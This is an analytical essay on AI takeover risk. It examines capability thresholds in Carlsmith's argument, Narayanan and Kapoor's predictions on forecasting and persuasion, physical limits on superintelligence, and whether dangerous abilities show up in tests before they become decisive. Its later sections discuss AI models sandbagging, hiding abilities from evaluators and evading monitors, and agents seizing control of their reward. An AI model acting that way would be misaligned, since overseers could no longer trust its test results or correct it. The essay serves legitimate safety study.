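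The forecast that an AI will seek power therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the AI could gain nearly all of it. A single AI with only expert human ability would be in much the same position as an ambitious employee, and its prospects would be good only if a great many others joined it. Tarsney's result suggests that instrumental convergence supports the argument mainly for people who already accept the strongest capability assumption, although some readers treat it as independent support because it concerns motives rather than abilities.

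More power for an AI doesn't always mean less for people. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so eager to please that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each of them has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when their goals conflict and they won't give way, so the danger again depends on the AI's goals. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AIs will have anything like random goals, and he leaves open how hard it will be to align them. But he notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

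### Shifting the bar for capability

Capability affects whether powerful AI is developed, whether it seeks power and whether it defeats humanity, so the term must have the same meaning at every step of an argument. The main mistake is to define powerful AI as less capable when arguing that it will come soon than when arguing that it would defeat humanity.

AI Impacts thinks that people often confuse the ability of one human with the ability of human society. Even with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, the Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would not replace the project's other workers. In some fields, though, such as mathematics, an AI only slightly better than the best human might solve a problem that has defeated everyone. Solving such a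 problem would therefore be poor evidence of how well an AI would do at work that needs factories and large teams.

Changing the assumed capability level partway through an argument inflates the risk estimate more when stronger AIs are also more likely to seek power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best AI anyone builds by some date has a 60% chance of being expert-level, a 20% chance of being far beyond any human organisation, and a 20% chance of being below expert level.

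| Invented figures | Expert-level AI | AI far beyond any human organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the best AI anyone builds | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that it is misaligned and seeks power | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that it then wins | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 1.2% | 7.2% |

The total risk is 8.4%. But a careless writer might multiply the 80% chance that AI will be at least expert-level by the 40% and 90% in the right-hand column. That gives 29%, more than three times the correct answer, although each number is correct for some kind of AI.

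To avoid the mistake, the writer can keep the bar at expert level throughout and average over every AI that clears it. A quarter of those AIs are of the stronger kind, so the average chance that an AI above the bar seeks power is 25%. The stronger kind makes up two fifths of the AIs that seek power, so the average chance of winning among those is 42%. Multiplying 80%, 25% and 42% gives 8.4% again. The writer can instead keep the bar at the higher level, which gives 7.2%, but then has to add the 1.2% from weaker systems separately.

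Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. A sceptic might say that only a vastly superhuman AI would count, but then judge its motives and chances by those of expert-level systems. They would multiply 20%, 20% and 10% to get 0.4%, about a twentieth of the correct figure.

### Whether Carlsmith shifts the bar

Carlsmith says openly that his capability threshold is low. It includes systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers. He describes it as closer to "necessary" than to "sufficient" for danger, and doubts that any threshold is both. In places, though, he supports later premises by describing something stronger, which raises the threshold. His opening argument concerns agents "much more intelligent than humans". When he discusses deception, he compares catching out a child with catching out "adults much smarter and more strategically sophisticated than yourself".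 An AI that beat people only at hacking and chemistry would meet his stated threshold but might still be a poor liar. He concedes in a footnote that his opening picture may need a fuller automation of human thinking than his definition requires.

His best defence is the structure of his calculation. He estimates each premise assuming only that the earlier ones are true, so each estimate should cover all the systems that meet the capability threshold, including weak ones. The fifth premise assumes that AIs seeking power have already done a trillion dollars of damage, which excludes the case where every system is too weak to matter, but he still gives it only 40%. He distinguishes "better than human" from "arbitrarily capable", and warns that an AI could surpass the best individual workers without surpassing the best organisations. He also lists things an AI might lack, including secrecy, money,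 computers and people to work for it.

If anything, his 65% for the first premise was cautious for such a low bar. Much of the evidence he cites for it concerns stronger systems than his definition requires. In one of his sources, a 2017 survey, experts estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median probability for this happening by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the researchers asked the question.

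The defence works for Carlsmith's own figures, but he also tells readers to use a more precise definition of capability if they want one, because the discussion "doesn't depend heavily on the details". The total probability does depend on the definition. If a reader has superintelligence in mind and raises the fifth premise from 40% to 95%, leaving the others unchanged, the total rises from 5% to 12%. If the same reader gives superintelligence only a 30% chance of being possible by 2070, the first premise must also be lowered, and the total falls to about 6%.

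## Whether greater intelligence brings enough power: predictions and results

Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that AIs which had begun to seek power and do serious damage would go on to disempower humanity. Anyone who puts the figure much higher needs a reason to think superior intelligence usually wins. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does, and they have made two testable predictions.

### People who use AI

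In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI and humans should be compared by their power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than by their intelligence. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another of these tools, so they compare AI with people who are using AI.

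Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their view, humans lose control only if capable systems gain power and then use it against people. Writers who fear superintelligence tend to think it is almost impossible to stop such systems from gaining power, so they try to make the AI's goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping systems from gaining power, for example by giving each one only the access its task requires and by monitoring what it does. When a job needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic tools and leave people in charge of the whole system.

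They also think that in many fields people are already close to the best possible performance. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay list three kinds of limit on human ability: computation in chess, the nature of the task itself in writing, and missing knowledge in medical research. A faster thinker has a large advantage only where computation is the limit, and Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

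*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the comparison with people using AI is "approximately true by construction". If the human side always includes the latest AI, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people, so no machine can ever surpass them. The paper also points out that intelligence and power have historically gone together. The most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent, but they can hire people who are more intelligent, such as physicists.

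The comparison also assumes that the AI acts in the interests of the people using it. If a misaligned AI worked against its owners, they would have only the AIs they could still trust, and how much weaker those were would matter a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simpler, more reliable systems could oversee more capable ones. That might work, but the evidence would have to come from testing such arrangements.

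In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or more sceptical of it after a breakthrough. This is consistent with their main thesis, that AI's effects depend on how people deploy it. But it also means that news about capabilities can hardly count against the thesis as a whole, which makes their two narrower predictions valuable.

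Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The trained people may work in teams and use automated tools, but only simple ones, so the objection to the general comparison has less force here. It still applies to some extent, because they say in their guide that advances in AI could also improve human performance, for example through better training for forecasters. The predictions have no deadline, but they don't need one because they are flat denials. The word "meaningfully" is less precise, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they haven't settled how much allowance to make for human weaknesses such as impatience.

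### Forecasting

Part of any forecaster's error is due to chance. Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it a probability q. The forecaster's expected Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster still expects a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who says 60% expects 0.22, so even unlimited intelligence could improve on that forecast by only 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor call the 0.21 "irreducible error", and they think trained people are already close to it.

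The true probability in this formula depends on the available information. Better polling makes elections easier to forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that the limit changes with data and training. They expect expert teams with fairly simple tools to extract nearly all the predictive information in the available data.

Since 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus has compared teams of its best professional forecasters with teams of AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots in the latest round by 0.26 points per question. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of one side's probability for what happened divided by the other's. The last column below expresses each average as a single example.

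| Round | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant | Bots' probability if professionals give 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | yes | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no | 49.9% |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction, the professionals were well ahead of the bots. By the summer of 2026, the gap was so small that two equally good teams would show a larger gap about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. The quality of the bots also mattered more than their number, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

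Results from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, support the same conclusion. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.081 on the test, compared with 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

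But the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute estimates statistically how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with the superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is sound, and the institute says its estimate becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus result doesn't have this problem because both teams forecast in the same season.

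ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current price on some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A price of 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies a chance of about 60%. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price, and that none beat it after correcting for the number of comparisons. A program that only copied the price would therefore look very skilled. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price.

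Both people and bots now rank near the top in open forecasting competitions. Humans took the top two positions in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and a bot came third. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the company behind another of the bots, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot was leading the summer Cup on 20 August. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

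As of December 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction still holds, but barely. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes AI as equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions, and "equal" fits the Metaculus result. The prediction also held in 2025, but that was weak evidence for it, because the bots were then far behind and almost nobody expected them to win right away. Results from now on will be more informative. If the bots level off where the professionals are, that will support the prediction, but if they keep improving at anything like the recent rate, it will soon fail.

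Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best people. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he considers the case for a limit, which rests on a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues. They found that prediction markets for American football and cinema takings beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict by using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters improve on crude guesses by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the markets' improvement in football.

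He then makes three rough guesses at how good a forecaster could become, based on past improvements in forecasting and on how far chess programs have surpassed people. If skilled humans have moved a prediction market to 50% on an event that will in fact happen, his guesses imply that the best possible AI would, on average, assign it a probability between 54% and 62%. Gains of this size would be worth a great deal to an investor, but they fall far short of the foresight needed for a plan with dozens of dependent steps.

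AI can also gain an advantage by being faster, even if it is no more accurate. Alexander's earlier *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a bot that answered a difficult question in five minutes for $8, where a team of people might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. One founder told him that a bot had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander asked whether it could repeat that return over another seven months, which would have brought the total to more than $100 billion, and the founder said no. The bot had already taken the easy money, and similar bots had started competing for the rest. In this case, skill quickly brought a lot of power, but the size of the market and competition from rivals limited its further growth.

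### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction, about whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests, is harder to judge because most experiments measure changes of opinion. In a Google DeepMind experiment that their essay discusses, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway, so these donations are weak evidence that AI can make someone act against their own interests.

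The same limitation applies to a 2025 experiment that *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites against them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate set topics online with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than people in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without them, it did about as well as people. The study measured how far participants said they agreed with a statement, and they could change their minds about a topic such as school uniforms without giving anything up.

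*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a much larger study that also measured opinions, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive arrangement moved views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. That is a large effect for one conversation, but the study measured a different ability from the one Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

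*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) tested persuasion with money at stake. People took a quiz that paid extra for correct answers and discussed the questions with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people chose it about 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. Wrong answers cost them money, so Claude got people to act against their own interests more often than the human persuaders did.

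This result counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it. The human persuaders had an incentive to win but no training, whereas the prediction concerns trained people. The participants also lost only small sums and didn't know that the advice was bad. Tricking people about a fact is easier than getting them to do something they know will hurt them. A decisive experiment would compare AI with professional negotiators or salespeople and make the participants' losses obvious and substantial, which ethics committees would be reluctant to allow.

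*AI is Not Normal Technology* also cites suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. If the chatbots contributed, the harm was grave. But people have also talked others into terrible acts, and these cases can't show whether AI is more persuasive than a trained person because they include no comparison.

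An AI no more persuasive than a person could still reach far more people. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to some dangerous request. A recruiter who approaches 20 people a day would need 500 days on average to find one. An AI holding a million conversations a day would find a hundred each day, but the other 999,900 people would refuse, and some of them would report it. The success rate per attempt therefore matters more than the number of attempts for an AI trying to act in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about this success rate.

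### Limits for any intellect

The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems will be able to do everything on any list of things AI supposedly can't do. That may prove true of many such lists, but no AI can overcome limits that come from physics or mathematics. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers what those limits would mean for an AI with arbitrarily large amounts of intelligence, memory and computing power. Anything such an AI couldn't do would also be impossible for a weaker one.

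They start with chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially, so a forecaster who measures the present almost perfectly will still be wrong before long. If the error doubles every D days, begins at e and makes the forecast useless when it reaches E, the forecast lasts

D × log₂(E / e)

days. Suppose D is two days, a plausible figure for large weather patterns. Measuring ten times as accurately then extends the forecast by 6.6 days. Measuring a thousand times as accurately extends it by 20 days, and a million times by 40. Each extra week costs about as much improvement in measurement as the last one, multiplied by eleven.

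The weather may be even harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. If halving the measurement error once adds two days to the forecast, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before, even perfect instruments could add no more than four days. This limit would also apply to a superintelligence.

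Chaos restricts prediction more than control, however. A pilot can't predict every gust but can correct for each one. A person who wants to burn down a forest doesn't need to know which tree will catch fire first. In the 1980s NASA exploited a chaotic system to send a spacecraft to a comet, using small engine burns and repeated passes by the moon. Chaos does rule out a long, detailed plan that works without adjustment. An AI that has to watch events and adjust leaves more traces for people to notice, but a plan that works in many futures needs little adjustment.

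The need for physical experiments is another obstacle. Suppose a researcher has a thousand possible explanations for a disease, only one of them correct, and each experiment gives a yes-or-no answer after a week. Nine answers can distinguish at most 512 possibilities, so no intellect can be sure of finding the right explanation with fewer than ten experiments. Testing the explanations one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average. Intelligence cuts the work from nearly ten years to ten weeks, but it can't guarantee an answer sooner than that.

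With enough money and laboratory equipment, a researcher could test all the possible explanations at once and finish in a week. But some experiments have a minimum length, since observing what a drug does to people over five years takes five years. A researcher might shorten such an experiment by finding an early sign that reliably predicts the later effect, but finding that sign also takes data. How far a superintelligence could get from existing data alone is an open question, and the answer probably varies by field.

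Existing data allowed AI to predict protein structures much more accurately. Laboratories used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, prediction accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Speed of thought wasn't the obstacle, so AlphaFold is a good counterexample to the idea that AI leaps ahead only in tasks like chess. But it learnt from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had determined over several decades. In a field without such a collection, somebody would have to create one first.

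The last of these limits is computational. For many problems, including finding the shortest route through a list of cities, nobody knows a method that is quick in every case. If the only method is to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices, a computer must check 2^n combinations. As with chaos, an enormous increase in resources then brings only a small gain. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more choices in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million.

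But this kind of hardness describes the worst case, and it rarely protects a particular target. In 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that none was shorter. Predicting how a protein folds is also hard in the worst case, at least in the simplified versions that theorists study, yet AlphaFold does well on the proteins that occur in nature. And a delivery company doesn't need the shortest route, because one that is 1% longer will do. An attacker can also search thousands of targets for an easy one.

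Cryptographers are the exception, because they deliberately generate cases they expect to be hard, but AI found unexpected weaknesses even in cryptography in 2026. Computational hardness therefore gives no general assurance that a superintelligence would fail. It is most useful as an argument against the assumption that such an AI could work out everything in advance by thought alone.

### Mathematics in 2026

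Expectations of a ceiling failed most clearly in mathematics, where neither chaotic systems nor the need for laboratory work limits progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry as evidence that models can do more than recombine what people already know. The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture and Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, make that evidence much stronger.

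Their proof extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement about a wider family of functions. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that a separate proof of the generalized hypothesis, by people working without AI, was announced the same day. If that proof is also correct, human mathematicians could solve the problem unaided, although they needed more than a century and a half to do it. The second proof makes the first weaker evidence that AI can do what people never could, but the first is still strong evidence that AI can contribute to work at the top of the human range.

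Narayanan and Kapoor could also point out that Alpöge is a person who used AI, so the proof fits their picture of human power growing through better tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology* would answer that this is how their comparison credits people with whatever AI achieves. To divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude, one would have to know how far each could have got without the other.

De Neufville had doubted that language models could forecast well because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but dropped that objection once they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. This is a reasonable update about reasoning ability, but the results support much less about power, because mathematics is unusually favourable to AI.

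The most important difference is that mathematical answers are easy to check. Suppose an AI has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a proof on each attempt. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts and a computer checks each one, it has a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and the failures waste only electricity. Now suppose it has the same chance of seizing control of a government, and that any failure leads people to shut it down. It gets one attempt, so its chance stays at one in 1,000. Developers can also train an AI on millions of mathematical problems with known answers, but there are few examples of successful coups, and nobody can rerun them.

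Mathematics has no opponent either. The Riemann hypothesis didn't become harder to prove when Alpöge and Claude started work on it, whereas a government that discovers an attack changes its passwords, arrests accomplices and cuts off electricity. A proof also doesn't give its finder control over anything. To turn knowledge into power, an AI would usually need equipment, money or people's cooperation, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to place the safeguards on access to these.

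Solving some checkable problems does lead directly to power, however. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and an attacker can often practise on a private copy of the software without alerting anyone. Traders also soon learn from prices whether a bet was good. An AI could therefore become very strong at hacking and finance by the same methods that made it strong at mathematics, and use the proceeds to hire people for work it can't do itself, such as running a laboratory or guarding a server. It would still risk those workers asking questions, making mistakes or going to the police, and it couldn't learn how many of them would by practising on copied software.

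## Whether dangerous capabilities can be observed before they are decisive

Developers can also test an AI's hacking and trading abilities while those abilities are still improving. If people can measure dangerous abilities while an AI is too weak to win, they can check in time whether AI is on course to be able to defeat humanity. Otherwise, the claim that it is on course remains an assumption until an AI makes an attempt.

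### The one-try argument

Yudkowsky and Soares think the central difficulty in aligning a superintelligence is the gap between the time before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone and the time after. Their argument, in the passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, amounts to this:

1. Engineers can test their safety methods only on AIs that are too weak to defeat humanity.
2. At some point people will depend on those methods to control an AI that is strong enough.
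3. If the methods fail then, nobody will be able to correct them.
4. The methods therefore have to work the first time, on a kind of AI that nobody has tested them on.

Engineers could still learn a great deal beforehand. The builders of a space probe, for example, test its parts on the ground. They can't repair the probe if it crashes on landing, but they can at least build another one.

Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees, and that people can fix problems during a middle period when AIs are about as hard to control as Microsoft. In 2001 Microsoft persuaded an American appeal court to overturn an order to break it up, but it still has to obey the courts. They also give the example of genetically engineering people to be more intelligent. After many generations the enhanced people could easily defeat everyone else, but there would have been plenty of chances to notice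 something going wrong. As evidence from AI itself, they argue that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about people who enslave dragons. In the story, it hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow up, because the adults will roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. The objection is fair, but the story does show that the two sides disagree about whether the behaviour of weaker AIs is good evidence of what more powerful ones will do.

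Dangerous capabilities might not be observable before they are decisive, even if AI capabilities grow smoothly. An AI that cares only about results, and would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 60%, behaves the same way when its chance is 5%, 30% or 59%. OpenAI's patches dealt with failures that people could see, so they are much weaker evidence about a failure that would appear only once an AI could take over.

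The reply from gradual development is stronger if there are many different AIs. Suppose developers independently train 20 misaligned AIs, and each will attempt a takeover once its chance of success reaches some minimum, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. When a takeover has a 10% chance of succeeding, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will try, and it would probably fail where people could see it. But if the 20 are copies of one model, they may well all wait for the same moment. Gradual growth therefore warns people about motives only if some AIs are impatient or make mistakes. People could learn about dangerous abilities from tests without waiting for an attempt.

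### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how AI's abilities are growing is METR's time horizon. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a human expert needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and computer security. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours.
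2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR checks for cheating and for runs that ended because the agent's computing allowance was too small.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If β is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one.

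A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

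*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), used new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizons of public models at up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour.

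People can forecast these numbers and be wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this guess was much too conservative, because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

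The doubling time also affects how reassuring a middle period should be. If that period covered a tenfold increase in time horizon, it would last nearly two years at the old rate of seven months per doubling. At 3.6 months it would last one year, and people would have to notice the problem, agree on it and fix it within that year.

### Why measurement is getting harder

METR also wrote in the title of its November update that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that models fail fewer and fewer of the test tasks. METR estimates a model's horizon from the task length at which success turns into failure, so if a model passes nearly everything, there is little evidence of how much longer a task it could complete. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of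 about thirteen months of progress at the current rate. Until it added new tasks, METR regarded any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

Longer tasks take more skilled work to calibrate. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Having ten people attempt a 27-hour task would take 270 hours of skilled work. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, having ten people attempt a task at the limit of next year's models would take about 2,700 hours.

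Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than they affect any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in these times included. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how quickly they double. But if METR gave its harder tasks to its better experts, the error would grow with task length and the doubling time would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

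Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were nearly all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A greater difficulty is that many important tasks have no answer a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving at hard-to-score tasks too, but measuring that progress depends on human judges, who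 are slower than a computer and may disagree.

Even perfect measurements of software skill wouldn't show how close an AI is to defeating humanity, because there is no scale relating the two. Similarly, a town that measures a rising river without knowing the height of its flood wall has good reason to prepare, but it can't predict when the water will come over the wall.

Outsiders also see the strongest models late, if at all. METR examined Anthropic's private evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to combine it, so publishing everything would not have settled how large the speedup was.

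### Reasons a capable model might fail a test

Passing a test without cheating proves that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may have it too. The testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. METR tries different set-ups on a small group of tasks before running the full test, because a poor set-up can make a good model look weak. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from usual. It might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining.

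A model's failure on a test for a dangerous ability is more reassuring if a model with that ability would be likely to pass. Suppose testers start with a 20% probability that a model has the ability, and a model without it always fails. If a model with the ability would pass 90% of the time, one failure lowers the probability to about 2%. If it would pass only half the time, the probability falls to about 11%. If it would always hide the ability, the probability stays at 20%.

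Repeating the test helps only when the failures have different causes. Ten independent failures at a test that a capable model passes half the time would bring the probability down to about 0.02%. But bad instructions would affect all ten attempts, and a model with a reason to fail the test would have the same reason each time.

### When hidden ability becomes unfalsifiable

"It may be hiding its ability" is a reasonable hypothesis about a particular model. It becomes unfalsifiable when its defender treats any score as proof that the model is dangerous, attributing low scores to deceit. By Bayes' theorem, if a high score would raise the probability that the model is dangerous, a low score must lower it at least a little.

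A model that hides an ability should differ in other ways from one that lacks it. It has to recognise the test, have some reason to fail, and fail convincingly every time. Testers can therefore look for evidence besides the score:

- They can compare related tasks. It is suspicious if a new model beats its predecessors at every kind of programming except the kind useful for attacks.
- They can briefly train the model on correct answers. A person who suddenly speaks fluent Russian after ten lessons probably knew it already, and a sudden jump in a model's score suggests the same.
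- They can read the reasoning that the model writes down before it answers. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of this reasoning helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading.
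- They can look for signs inside the model, using interpretability tools that try to translate its internal activity into words.

None of these checks is conclusive. The written reasoning may leave out what matters, and the checklist relies on the company's honesty. But a defender who says the model also evaded each further check is assuming a more capable model each time. A model needs little skill to fail a quiz on purpose, but it would need much more to produce misleading reasoning, control how fast it learns and disguise its internal activity.

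That assumption is itself about capability, so developers can test it by telling a model to conceal something and checking whether their methods catch it. METR (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which AI agents pursued a second task besides their official one while another model looked for signs of it. The monitor's success rate depended on the capabilities of both models. If a check reliably catches deliberate concealment, finding none in a similar model is real evidence that nothing is hidden. A sceptic shouldn't cite the same result as proof when the check usually misses concealment, because it then shows very little.

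*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticises the standard of evidence in research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. She may have invented a new word, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird", and a single anecdote can't show which. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was mostly copying or responding to his teachers.

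Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in studies of scheming: too much reliance on striking anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what scheming is, and a readiness to describe models as if they had human beliefs and desires. They wanted researchers to state a hypothesis and compare it with more ordinary explanations, but they didn't argue that AI can't scheme or that the risk isn't worth studying. For sandbagging, a good control would be the same test with the motive removed. If a model does badly only when its instructions mention that a high score will lead to retraining, something about the threat is affecting its answers. A model that does equally badly in both conditions may just be bad at the task.

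The criticism also applies to reassuring anecdotes. A transcript of a model declining to misbehave is no better evidence than a transcript of one blackmailing somebody, unless researchers also report how often each happens and what changes the rate.

### Tests that cannot be both safe and informative

In 2024 the computer scientist Michael Cohen and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued that for some AIs no amount of care would make testing adequate. Their article in *Science*, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, concerns AIs that plan over long periods to get as much reward as possible. Such an agent would have a reason to take control of its reward away from people, who might otherwise withhold it. To find out whether it would really do so, testers have two options:

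1. They can give it a real opportunity to escape human control. If it takes the opportunity, the test has caused the disaster it was meant to prevent.
2. They can give it no real opportunity. If the agent can tell, it has every reason to behave well, and its good behaviour shows nothing.

Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should prohibit anyone from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind. They also concluded that regulators should identify these agents partly by the resources needed to build them, instead of waiting for test results.

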